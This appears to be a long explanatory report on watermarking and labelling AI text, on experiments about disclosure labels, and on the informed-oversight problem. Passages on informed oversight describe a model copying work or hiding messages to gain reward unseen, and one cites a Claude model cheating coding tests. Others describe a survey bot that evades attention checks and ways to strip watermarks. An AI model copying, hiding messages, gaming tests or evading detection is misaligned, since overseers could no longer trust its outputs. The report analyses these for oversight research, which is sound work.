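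In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) concluded that no single technique met all the requirements in EU law. Watermarks that survive editing are open to spoofing, in which someone alters a marked text so that the provider appears responsible for the new content. Signed records resist forgery but are easy to remove. Using both doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can remove the signed record and then alter the watermarked text.

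### Why companies began marking text in 2026

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it used one. In an April 2023 company survey, which Willison (2024) quotes from press coverage, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. If only one company marked its text, it would lose customers, and cheats would move to a competitor. When OpenAI explained in 2024 why it had not used the watermark, it instead emphasized that the mark was trivial to remove and that detection could hurt non-native speakers who used ChatGPT to improve their English, according to The Decoder (2024).

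A legal duty for every provider reduces that disadvantage. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. On June 10, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting these requirements. About 190 organizations signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The duties took effect on August 2, 2026, and providers had until December 2 to make existing systems comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

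The marking duty has an exception for assistive functions such as correcting grammar. Article 50 also has a separate rule on visible labels for publishers. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) explains that AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label unless an accountable human editor has reviewed it, and that an AI-written novel needs none. So a news article written entirely by AI and reviewed by an editor can carry a hidden watermark but no visible label. Despite that article's headline, a lightly proofread email will probably carry no detectable mark.

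The companies made different choices about where to mark text and who may check it:

| Company | Method | Text that carries the mark | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Heavily restricted, according to Aaronson |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, with no opt-out | Private preview for eligible organizations |
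| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

Anthropic first marked text from models launched on or after August 2 and has since extended the mark to older ones. The December version of *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p settings. OpenAI announced its plan on October 5 and said that the EU rollout would take several weeks. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarks and detectors as "early technologies with significant limitations".

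### Who gets to check

How these watermarks work is public, but testing a text for one requires the provider's key. Bray (2026) observes in *Text Watermarking* that providers can offer a checking service or refuse it to anyone they consider not entitled to it. When Anthropic announced its watermark, the investor Bill Gurley said that a company would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if no one else could read the mark. According to The Next Web, Anthropic responded that it would offer a free detection service to anyone. Four months later, access is limited to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some companies that have to check their own output. Anthropic says it plans to widen access.

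OpenAI cites the risk of missed marks and false alarms as a reason for caution, and a public detector would also let people edit a text until the mark disappeared. But restricted access is a problem for the people who most obviously need a detector. Aaronson's colleagues have been "begging" for a way to check whether students used AI, and he mostly sends them to Pangram, which needs no key.

Nemecek and colleagues worry more about people who are falsely accused. The company that made the model sets the threshold, decides who may run the test and settles disputes about the result. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives an error rate, so an accused student has no figure to cite in their defense. Some watermark designs let anyone with a public key verify a mark but not forge one, so companies that keep detection secret do so partly by choice.

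Outsiders also can't verify Anthropic's assurance that the mark identifies no one. The published method doesn't record a user's identity, but a company could give each customer a different key and then check which key matches a text. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a system with one key for everybody. Nemecek and colleagues have no evidence that any company uses separate keys this way, and they argue that only an independent audit of the keys could settle the question.

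### What a positive result means

If a detector finds Claude's mark, a Claude model was probably involved at some point. Anthropic says the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A person who wrote a report in Polish and had Claude translate it could get the same result as someone who had Claude write the whole report.

As with any detector, the probability of that involvement depends on the threshold and the base rate. If 5% of the texts an institution receives carry OpenAI's mark, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would make about 81% of positive results correct. With a detection rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, similar to Mistral's figures, about 98% would be correct. An institution that plans to accuse people should use the stricter threshold, even though it would miss more marked texts.

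Watermarks have an advantage over ordinary detectors because the developer of a well-designed watermark can calculate its false-alarm rate from the behavior of random numbers, without sampling human writing. A simple vocabulary or a predictable style should therefore not put an innocent writer at greater risk of a false alarm. But people who rely on AI to translate or polish their work will still produce more marked text than others, an unfairness OpenAI worried about in 2024.

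An overseer can conclude much less from a negative result. The text may be too short, or someone may have paraphrased it. It may also come from another company's model, whose text Anthropic's key cannot detect, or from a downloadable model with no watermark. A negative result is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text unaided, unless the overseer already knows which model the writer would have used.

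Neither a positive nor a negative watermark test is evidence about correctness, since a model's right and wrong answers go through the same sampling. The sampler works only with probabilities, so the watermark key can determine factual details as well as the low-stakes choices Anthropic describes, such as the one between "overcast" and "grey". If a model is unsure whether a treaty dates from 1921 or 1923, the key will determine which date it writes, just as chance would have without a watermark.

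The mark can survive a change that makes a correct answer dangerous. Suppose Claude writes a 400-token answer about a medicine containing the words "do not double the dose", and someone deletes "not". If the numbers depend on the four preceding tokens, the deletion disturbs the scores of only about four of the remaining tokens. The detector would still correctly report that Claude was probably involved.

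## Does telling readers that a text came from AI improve their judgement?

An institution that finds a watermark can label the text as AI-generated for readers. To know whether the label improves their judgment, we need to measure separately how often they accept true and false claims. Suppose readers accept 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones. If a label lowers both figures by 10 points, readers trust the text less, but they are no better at telling true claims from false ones. If half of the claims are true, 65% of their verdicts are right with or without the label. Their judgment improves only if acceptance of false claims falls by more than acceptance of true ones.

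A label can help readers judge whether a text is correct only if AI and human texts are wrong at different rates. In the oncology study, the specialists and the model gave potentially harmful answers about equally often, so labels should have helped readers very little there.

### Labeled work loses trust

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how people respond when someone admits to using AI. They ran 13 experiments on tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art, with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Disclosure lowered trust in the person every time, and rewording it or making it mandatory did not prevent the loss. They attribute this to people seeing AI use as a less legitimate way to do the work. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought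 AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

Those experiments measured trust in a person, but labels also lower ratings of the work itself. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they believed AI had made them. *LLM or Human?* cites a similar result for text by Zhu and colleagues. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw an article with an AI label and the other half saw the same article without one. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether labels have this effect, possibly because many relied on volunteers.

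Suspecting that a text came from AI can affect readers' judgement in the same way as being told. *LLM or Human?* asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts. Some were the original human versions, and a small Llama model had edited or written the others. The readers couldn't reliably tell which were which, but they were confident in their guesses, and the guesses affected their ratings. They must therefore have marked down some abstracts that people had written unaided, because they suspected AI use. Overall, they rated the abstracts that AI had edited highest and those it had written from scratch lowest.

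The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. A one-line disclosure barely changed trust, but a detailed one lowered it. This is odd, because the detailed version also said that a human editor had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

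The same study provides some evidence that disclosure makes readers more careful. Participants could spend a token, which they thought was in limited supply, to see an article's source. They did this least often without a disclosure and most often with a detailed one. Checking sources could well improve judgment, but the study did not test whether participants became better at spotting errors. All participants also read the articles without disclosures first, so growing used to the task could explain some of the increase.

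### Unlabeled content gains credibility

Labels can also affect how people see unlabeled content. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that when fact-checking warnings appeared on some headlines, people believed those headlines less but believed the others slightly more. This is called the implied truth effect, because readers seem to take the lack of a warning as a sign that someone has checked the headline. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) note in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that the effect persists even after the labeling policy is explained to participants.

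Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with real news photographs and half with images that AI had made or altered. Two of the three groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI images. With either label, belief that the pictured event had happened fell by just under 0.3 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabeled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth as much.

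Some of that rise was reasonable, because an unlabeled image was more likely to be genuine in the groups that saw labels. Only three of the nine unlabeled images in those groups came from AI, compared with six of the 12 images in the group without labels. The rise was also larger for real photographs than for unlabeled AI images, though that difference could be due to chance. The labels probably improved judgment in this experiment, because the real photographs showed real events while the AI images came from a fact-checking team's files.

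In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 American and European participants judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. Half of the claims with each kind of image were false, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true. Compared with participants who saw no labels, those who saw them still believed claims with labeled images less, including the true ones. They also found false claims with human-made images more credible.

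The even split may understate how useful labels are for images on social media. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they wrote some of the captions themselves. However, they were searching fact-checking sites, which mostly collect falsehoods. Everyday text is probably closer to the even split, since people use models to write accurate reports as well as misleading ones. A manager who has staff label their AI-assisted reports should therefore take care to read the unlabeled ones just as closely, because people make mistakes too.

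### Distrust when sources are mixed

The penalty for AI text also depends on what else people think they are reading. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), participants rated how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles, on a scale from 0 to 100. People had written all of the profiles. One group believed this, while another believed that AI had written them all. The average rating was 66.6 in both groups.

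In a later experiment, Jakesch and colleagues used profiles that earlier readers had found either AI-like or human-like. When participants thought that hosts had written all the profiles, the AI-like ones scored 1.8 points higher than the human-like ones. When participants were told that AI had written some of the profiles, the AI-like ones scored about 2.5 points lower with labels and about 1.3 points lower without them. The researchers call this distrust the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

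Participants seem to have used the source as a clue only when it could distinguish one host from another. If they had simply thought that AI made profiles less reliable, they should also have given lower ratings when they believed AI had written all of them. Requiring labels on AI text makes differences in source visible, so it could create distrust even if nobody has learned anything new about how accurate AI text is.

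In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 people videos of speakers telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Some videos were unaltered, some had retouching and a virtual background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. The AI processing lowered viewers' trust and their confidence in their own judgments, particularly when they saw a mixture of videos, but it didn't change how well they could tell lies from truth.

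### A label for the source, or for the purpose

On August 2, 2026, the EU began requiring chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The week before, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade.

In one experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier chatbots had persuaded people on them. The chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim of persuading. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot worked the same way in all three groups.

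| Disclosure | Average change in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | +12.6 points |
| AI label | +13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | +6.3 |

The plain label did not measurably reduce persuasion, even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. Disclosing the instructions cut the effect roughly in half. The reduction was 6.8 points compared with the plain label (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

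An ordinary significance test can't establish that the label made no difference. It asks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were zero, and a small or noisy study can easily miss an effect that exists. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore also ran an equivalence test, which works as follows:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest effect that they would consider important. Here it was 3.7 points in either direction, or 0.15 standard deviations.
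2. They test whether the data rule out a reduction that large, and separately whether they rule out an increase that large.
3. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researchers conclude that the true effect lies between the two limits. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval fits inside them.

After allowing for differences between the policies, the label increased persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This interval is well inside the limits, so the effect counts as negligible under the test. The label could still have reduced persuasion by nearly 2 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The conclusion also depends on the chosen limits. Some regulators might care about a reduction of 3.7 points, which would have been more than a quarter of the chatbot's effect.

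The label had little chance to work, because 98–99% of participants in every group said they had talked with an AI, including those who saw no label. Nearly 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a label reveals something new. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, because it tested written policy messages, whose source is less obvious than a chatbot's. The label did not make those messages less persuasive.

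Learning the chatbot's instructions gives people a better reason to change their minds than learning that it is an AI, because a long list of facts is weaker evidence when the model was told to defend one side. Participants who saw the instructions silently argued back more. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, so they weren't just ending the conversation early.

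Although the disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive, the experiment did not measure whether it helped participants separate the chatbot's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. It may have made them discount both. The warnings of political bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had a similar drawback, since they made accurate corrections less effective.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't say which part of the disclosure mattered most. Reading that a chatbot was told to hide its goal might put people off more than the goal itself. Such a disclosure works only if whoever runs the chatbot describes its instructions honestly. Still, an overseer can often ask for similar information, such as whether the person who commissioned a report told the model which conclusion to support.

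### Warnings about flattery

A warning can also describe a known fault of the model. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

One group saw no label, and three groups saw a banner throughout the chat. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the difference from the group without a label in standard deviations, with some 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

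| | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

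The plain AI label again had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings lowered trust and made people see the chatbot as less objective and less worth returning to. But the warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them, which is a stronger conclusion than their results support. They had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if its confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They tested two warnings on two outcomes, and only the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship meets that standard. In the other three comparisons, the interval includes improvements of up to 0.17 to 0.20. The effects on trust were also small, and the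 drop of 0.11 in trust in the chatbot's performance is hardly different from the drop of 0.08 or 0.09 in people's belief that they were right. Only the drop in trust is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the warnings affected the two differently.

Even the largest improvement consistent with the data would probably leave much of the harm. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who chatted live with a flattering model believed more strongly that they were right than people who chatted with a critical one, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation of these answers is about 1.5 points, an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points, less than a third of that difference. Under the same assumption, willingness to repair the relationship would improve by up to about 0.26 points, around half of the 0.49 points by which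 flattery lowered it. The new experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so it can't directly measure how much of the harm a warning removes.

The effect is probably weak partly because everyone sees the same banner. It warns that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong, but a user who already feels in the right can assume that this applies to someone else. People also felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot when they saw the warnings. To help someone judge their own case, a warning would probably have to give them a reason to doubt the particular answer they received.

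### Other reasons to label

This evidence doesn't refute the view that readers have a right to know when AI wrote what they are reading, because such a right doesn't depend on whether they use the information well. Many readers also want to be told. About two-thirds of the participants in the study by Prajod and colleagues preferred detailed disclosures, even though these were the ones that lowered trust. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reports that social media users generally value AI labels and want them on all AI-generated content.

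The evidence counts against using labels as a safety measure. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings give a false sense of protection, and a company could cite its warning instead of fixing a model that flatters people.

Labels could also help hold people accountable, but a plain AI label does little for this because it names nobody. EU rules on political advertising go further and require advertisements to name their sponsors. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the plain AI label had neither effect.

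Disclosure rules that rely on honesty also penalize people who disclose, while those who keep quiet often escape the penalty. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust when a third party exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. Suppose the loss from exposure is twice the loss from disclosure. Someone who cares only about being trusted then does better to keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. Better detectors raise that chance, which makes disclosure the safer choice for more people.

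## When does it matter how an output was produced?

A teacher who sets an essay wants the student to practice writing, so an essay from ChatGPT defeats the purpose even if every sentence in it is right. A pollster wants to know what people think, so a plausible answer that no person gave is useless. In these cases the overseer needs to know who or what produced the text, which is what a detector is meant to determine. Sometimes, though, the overseer needs to know something else about an output's origin, such as whether its ideas came from somebody else's work.

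### A copied story that reads as original

In 2016 Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem. Someone who trains an AI by rewarding its outputs may be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones without knowing how the AI produced them.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write original stories by rewarding each story for how good and how original it seems. The model can write a mediocre story of its own or lightly disguise a good one from an obscure magazine. Unless the developer knows the magazine, the copy gets a higher reward, so the model learns to copy. Rereading the story won't reveal the copying, because the same words would have been original if the model had come up with them independently. A detector won't reveal it either, since it would correctly classify both stories as written by a model.

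*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a page on LessWrong, gives examples where being more capable than the AI isn't enough for an overseer to judge its output. In one, an AI earns a reward for filling in part of a Sudoku grid in a way that fits some complete solution. The AI finds a solution and submits part of it. The overseer is better at Sudoku, but most of the solutions it finds don't match that part, so it can't tell whether the part fits a complete solution. The grid would have to be far larger than a newspaper's for this to be hard. In another example, the AI should produce pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in them. The overseer can't distinguish pictures with a message from pictures without one, so it has to give them all the same score. The AI knows something from having done the work that the overseer can't work out from the result.

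The Sudoku case is easy to fix by asking for the complete solution and checking that. The cat pictures are harder because an AI can prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but has no comparable way to show that there is no message. Originality is hard to prove for the same reason. A model could prove that it copied a story by naming the source, but no single document would prove that it copied nothing.

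### Ways to inform the overseer

The most direct remedy is to let the overseer watch the AI at work. If the model looked up the magazine story while writing, the overseer could see this in a log of its searches. If the model memorized the story during training, there is no search to log, so the overseer would have to understand how the model works internally, which jessicat considers a serious drawback.

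Christiano also suggested rewarding the model for explaining its output. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders points out that this fails when an honest explanation lowers the score. Suppose the copied story gets 8 points if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if the overseer knows the truth, while the model's own story gets 4. If a good explanation adds 3 points, copying and admitting it scores 5, writing an original story and explaining it scores 7, and copying in silence scores 8. With a bonus of more than 4 points, writing an original story and explaining it would score highest, but only if the overseer could tell a truthful explanation from an invented one.

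Another of his proposals relies on rare checks with heavy penalties. If copying gains the model g points and a check exposes it with probability p, a penalty larger than g/p makes the expected penalty exceed the gain. An overseer could compare each story with one book chosen at random from a library of a million. If the source is in the library, the chance of finding it is one in a million, so a gain of one point requires a penalty of more than a million points. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* assumes that the overseer can draw up a set of clues that always includes one that would expose the model, and that the model correctly understands the penalty. The second assumption is hard to meet, because a model that learns from experience would almost never receive the penalty. False alarms are another problem, because if a check wrongly condemned one honest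 story in a million, honest writing would carry the same expected penalty as copying.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues restated the difficulty as "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report the information it has when its overseers can observe only part of the situation. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes it, a model might learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what it internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence. The two give the same answer to every question the judge gets right, so training on those questions can't favor one over the other. The same paper proposes training a model under many stated levels of oversight, from poor to good, then asking it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly to an evaluator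 better than any in its training.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps informed oversight as a principle but narrows the goal. The goal is now feedback on one output at a time that is as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think. One method is debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. If one submitted a plagiarized story, the other could name the magazine it came from, and the judge would only have to compare two texts. This seems promising for plagiarism because both copies have probably memorized the same stories. It would work less well if the model had absorbed a plot but couldn't identify its source, and DeepMind lists reasons that an AI can't put into words among the open problems.

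### Copied ideas in research proposals

Something close to Christiano's example has happened in AI research. In 2024, Si and colleagues had experts compare research proposals written by people with proposals from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the experts rated the AI's as more novel. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume that the proposals might be plagiarized and to look for the sources.

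The experts examined 50 AI-generated research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the code from Si's group, on language technology topics that the experts had named as their specialties. The other 14 were examples that the developers of two AI research systems had chosen to publish. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that the method took a significant portion from two or three papers. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score according to their reply.

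The source's authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure was 36% when cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach those authors were included. The published showcases did no better than the new proposals, with 5 of 14 confirmed, compared with 7 of 36.

One of the showcased proposals was to measure a language model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had used the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", and its authors agreed that the proposal matched their work. The reviewers recruited by Si's group were also experts, but they had not noticed the match. They had been asked how novel and feasible the idea was, and nothing in the text gave them a reason to look for a source.

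People told to find copying may find too much of it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The confirmed figures allow for this. More importantly, nobody searched human proposals in the same way, so the 24% can't show that AI systems copy more than researchers do. The systems are also from 2024, and current models may be more original.

Automated checks did poorly. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested how often language models recognized them as copies:

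| What the checker had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The plagiarism service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar identified none of the copies in a subset of 36. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the table shows only detection rates, and a checker that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%. Still, the drop from the first row to the second suggests that finding the source is harder than recognizing the copy. This is the difficulty that informed oversight describes, because the overseer could judge fairly well if they knew one missing fact about the process.

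A detector of AI text can't establish whether a document was plagiarized. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple word-counting classifier could distinguish AI titles from human ones 94.2% of the time, but most of the AI proposals were not confirmed copies, and people plagiarize too. At most, a flag could help a reviewer choose which documents to search longer for copying.

Knowing that an AI produced a piece of work can also help a reviewer decide which mistakes to look for. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AIs doing research will make errors that people rarely make. For example, an AI might store a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who assumed a person had written the test might never check the file name. The paper also predicts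 that training AIs for approval will leave mainly the errors that reviewers are worst at catching, so reviewers' usual habits would help least with the errors that remain.

### Human judgments that come from a model

Developers who pay people to rate answers, and psychologists who pay people to fill in surveys, want evidence about people. If the participants get their responses from a chatbot, those responses are evidence about the chatbot instead, even if they are sensible and well written.

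In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The task came from a study of how information gets lost as people retell it, so even an accurate summary would have been worthless if a model had written it. They trained a classifier on earlier human summaries and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, and recorded what the workers typed and pasted. Depending on the threshold, the classifier attributed 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries to a language model. At the stricter threshold, it flagged 15 summaries, all of which involved pasting, and none of the five that workers had typed entirely in the text box. With so few summaries, the true share could have been from 20% to 61%.

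Writing text is the task for which people are most tempted to use a chatbot, and these studies of crowd work and surveys did not examine raters who compare answers for training. But even modest AI use among raters could matter a great deal. In the earlier example, raters preferred the answer with an invented statistic 60% of the time, and training raised the share of such answers from 20% to 65%. If a third of those raters let a model decide, and the model picks the answer with the statistic 90% of the time, the recorded preference rises to 70% and the same training produces invented statistics in 95% of answers. A model that tended to reject invented statistics would have the opposite effect and might improve the answers, but the developer would still be wrong to think that people had asked for the change.

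A text detector can't find this kind of AI use, because a rater chooses between two answers with a click, which leaves no text to analyze. The developer would need evidence about the process, such as keystrokes or checks on the browser, and software can imitate some of that too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that fills in surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini. On each run, the program is given an invented person's age, income, education and home state. It remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse like a human, and types one key at a time with occasional typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and supply answers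 that confirmed it.

Westwood showed that such a program can work, but not how many are in use. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tried to measure this with 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses likely came from something other than a person. The share was around 16% among the remaining 400, which came from Mechanical Turk. Even those responses were probably from old-fashioned scripted bots, because their answers were poor, whereas the chatbots that the researchers tried on the survey outperformed people on nearly all measures.

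The survey company Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool and that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome. In a trial, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. Those 125 came from only five agents, one of them Prolific's own, so the low figure is convincing for ordinary agents but less so for one designed to evade this check. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms and found large differences between the platforms.

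Other figures are much higher. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. In a pilot study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though people also paste for innocent reasons. These figures concern a different behavior from the figure of under 1%, so they don't contradict it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a model, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that operate on a survey platform unaided and maintain a false identity there. They consider the last far harder to achieve than what Westwood demonstrated. One of them works for Prolific and another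 used to advise it, but the distinction is still useful.

Overseers of survey data should ask whether a response reports the respondent's own opinion. Someone who uses a model to tidy the grammar of an opinion has still reported that opinion, but someone who asks the model what to think has not. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* makes a similar distinction between AI that changes how an answer reads and AI that shapes the response itself. A detector might flag both. Even a perfect detector would also pass bad data written by humans. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes finding that apparent bots were often people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

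### AI reviews of research papers

In late 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of the reviews he had received on his submissions to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, because they were unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's reviews, and Pangram's chief executive replied the next day, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025).

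Pangram classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, but it also ran a control on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. The detector classified none of those as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited. Errors at those rates can't explain the result, which also fits the upward trend from earlier AI conferences, where estimates were lower.

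The organizers' response focused on mistakes. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the policy makes reviewers responsible for whatever they submit, and the conference can reject a reviewer's own papers over false claims or invented references. This is reasonable for the arguments in a review, such as a claim that a proof contains an error, because an editor can check them regardless of who wrote them.

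But a review also contains a recommendation, and editors count the recommendations. Suppose that half of the submitted papers deserve acceptance and that each reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time. If three independent reviewers all recommend acceptance, the chance that the paper deserves it is 98%. If all three gave the paper to the same model and got the same verdict, the editor has only one opinion, and the chance is 80%. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about AI research generally, because systems that share training data and weights tend to make the same mistakes.

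ICLR had nearly four reviews per paper. If the AI-generated ones were spread at random, about one paper in five would have had at least two of them. Different models or prompts would make their verdicts less alike, so the loss would usually be smaller than in the example. But an editor can allow for the loss only by knowing which reviews came from a model. A reliable detector provides that information, which reading the reviews one by one would not.

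### When only the result matters

Some outputs can be checked so well that it hardly matters who or what produced them. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" when success can be verified and experts agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. DeepMind likewise considers amplified oversight unnecessary when an algorithm can verify the behavior.

Suppose 20% of a model's programs and 10% of a programmer's are wrong, and a set of tests catches 99% of wrong programs from either source and never rejects a correct one. Among programs that pass, about 0.25% of the model's and 0.11% of the programmer's are wrong. The tests reduce the difference between the two sources from ten percentage points to about a seventh of a point. If the tests caught only half of the wrong programs, the shares would be 11% and 5%, and it would still matter who wrote the program.

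The calculation assumes that the tests catch the same share of wrong programs from both sources. This assumption can fail if the model has an incentive to beat the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs will pass. So before relying on the tests, an overseer should find out whether the program's author, human or AI, could see or change them.

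## Which checks find errors that a fluent answer hides?

A test runs a program and compares its output with the expected output, so confident comments and tidy formatting don't affect whether the program passes. Most other checks depend at some point on a person or a model reading the answer, and polish can influence how they judge it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

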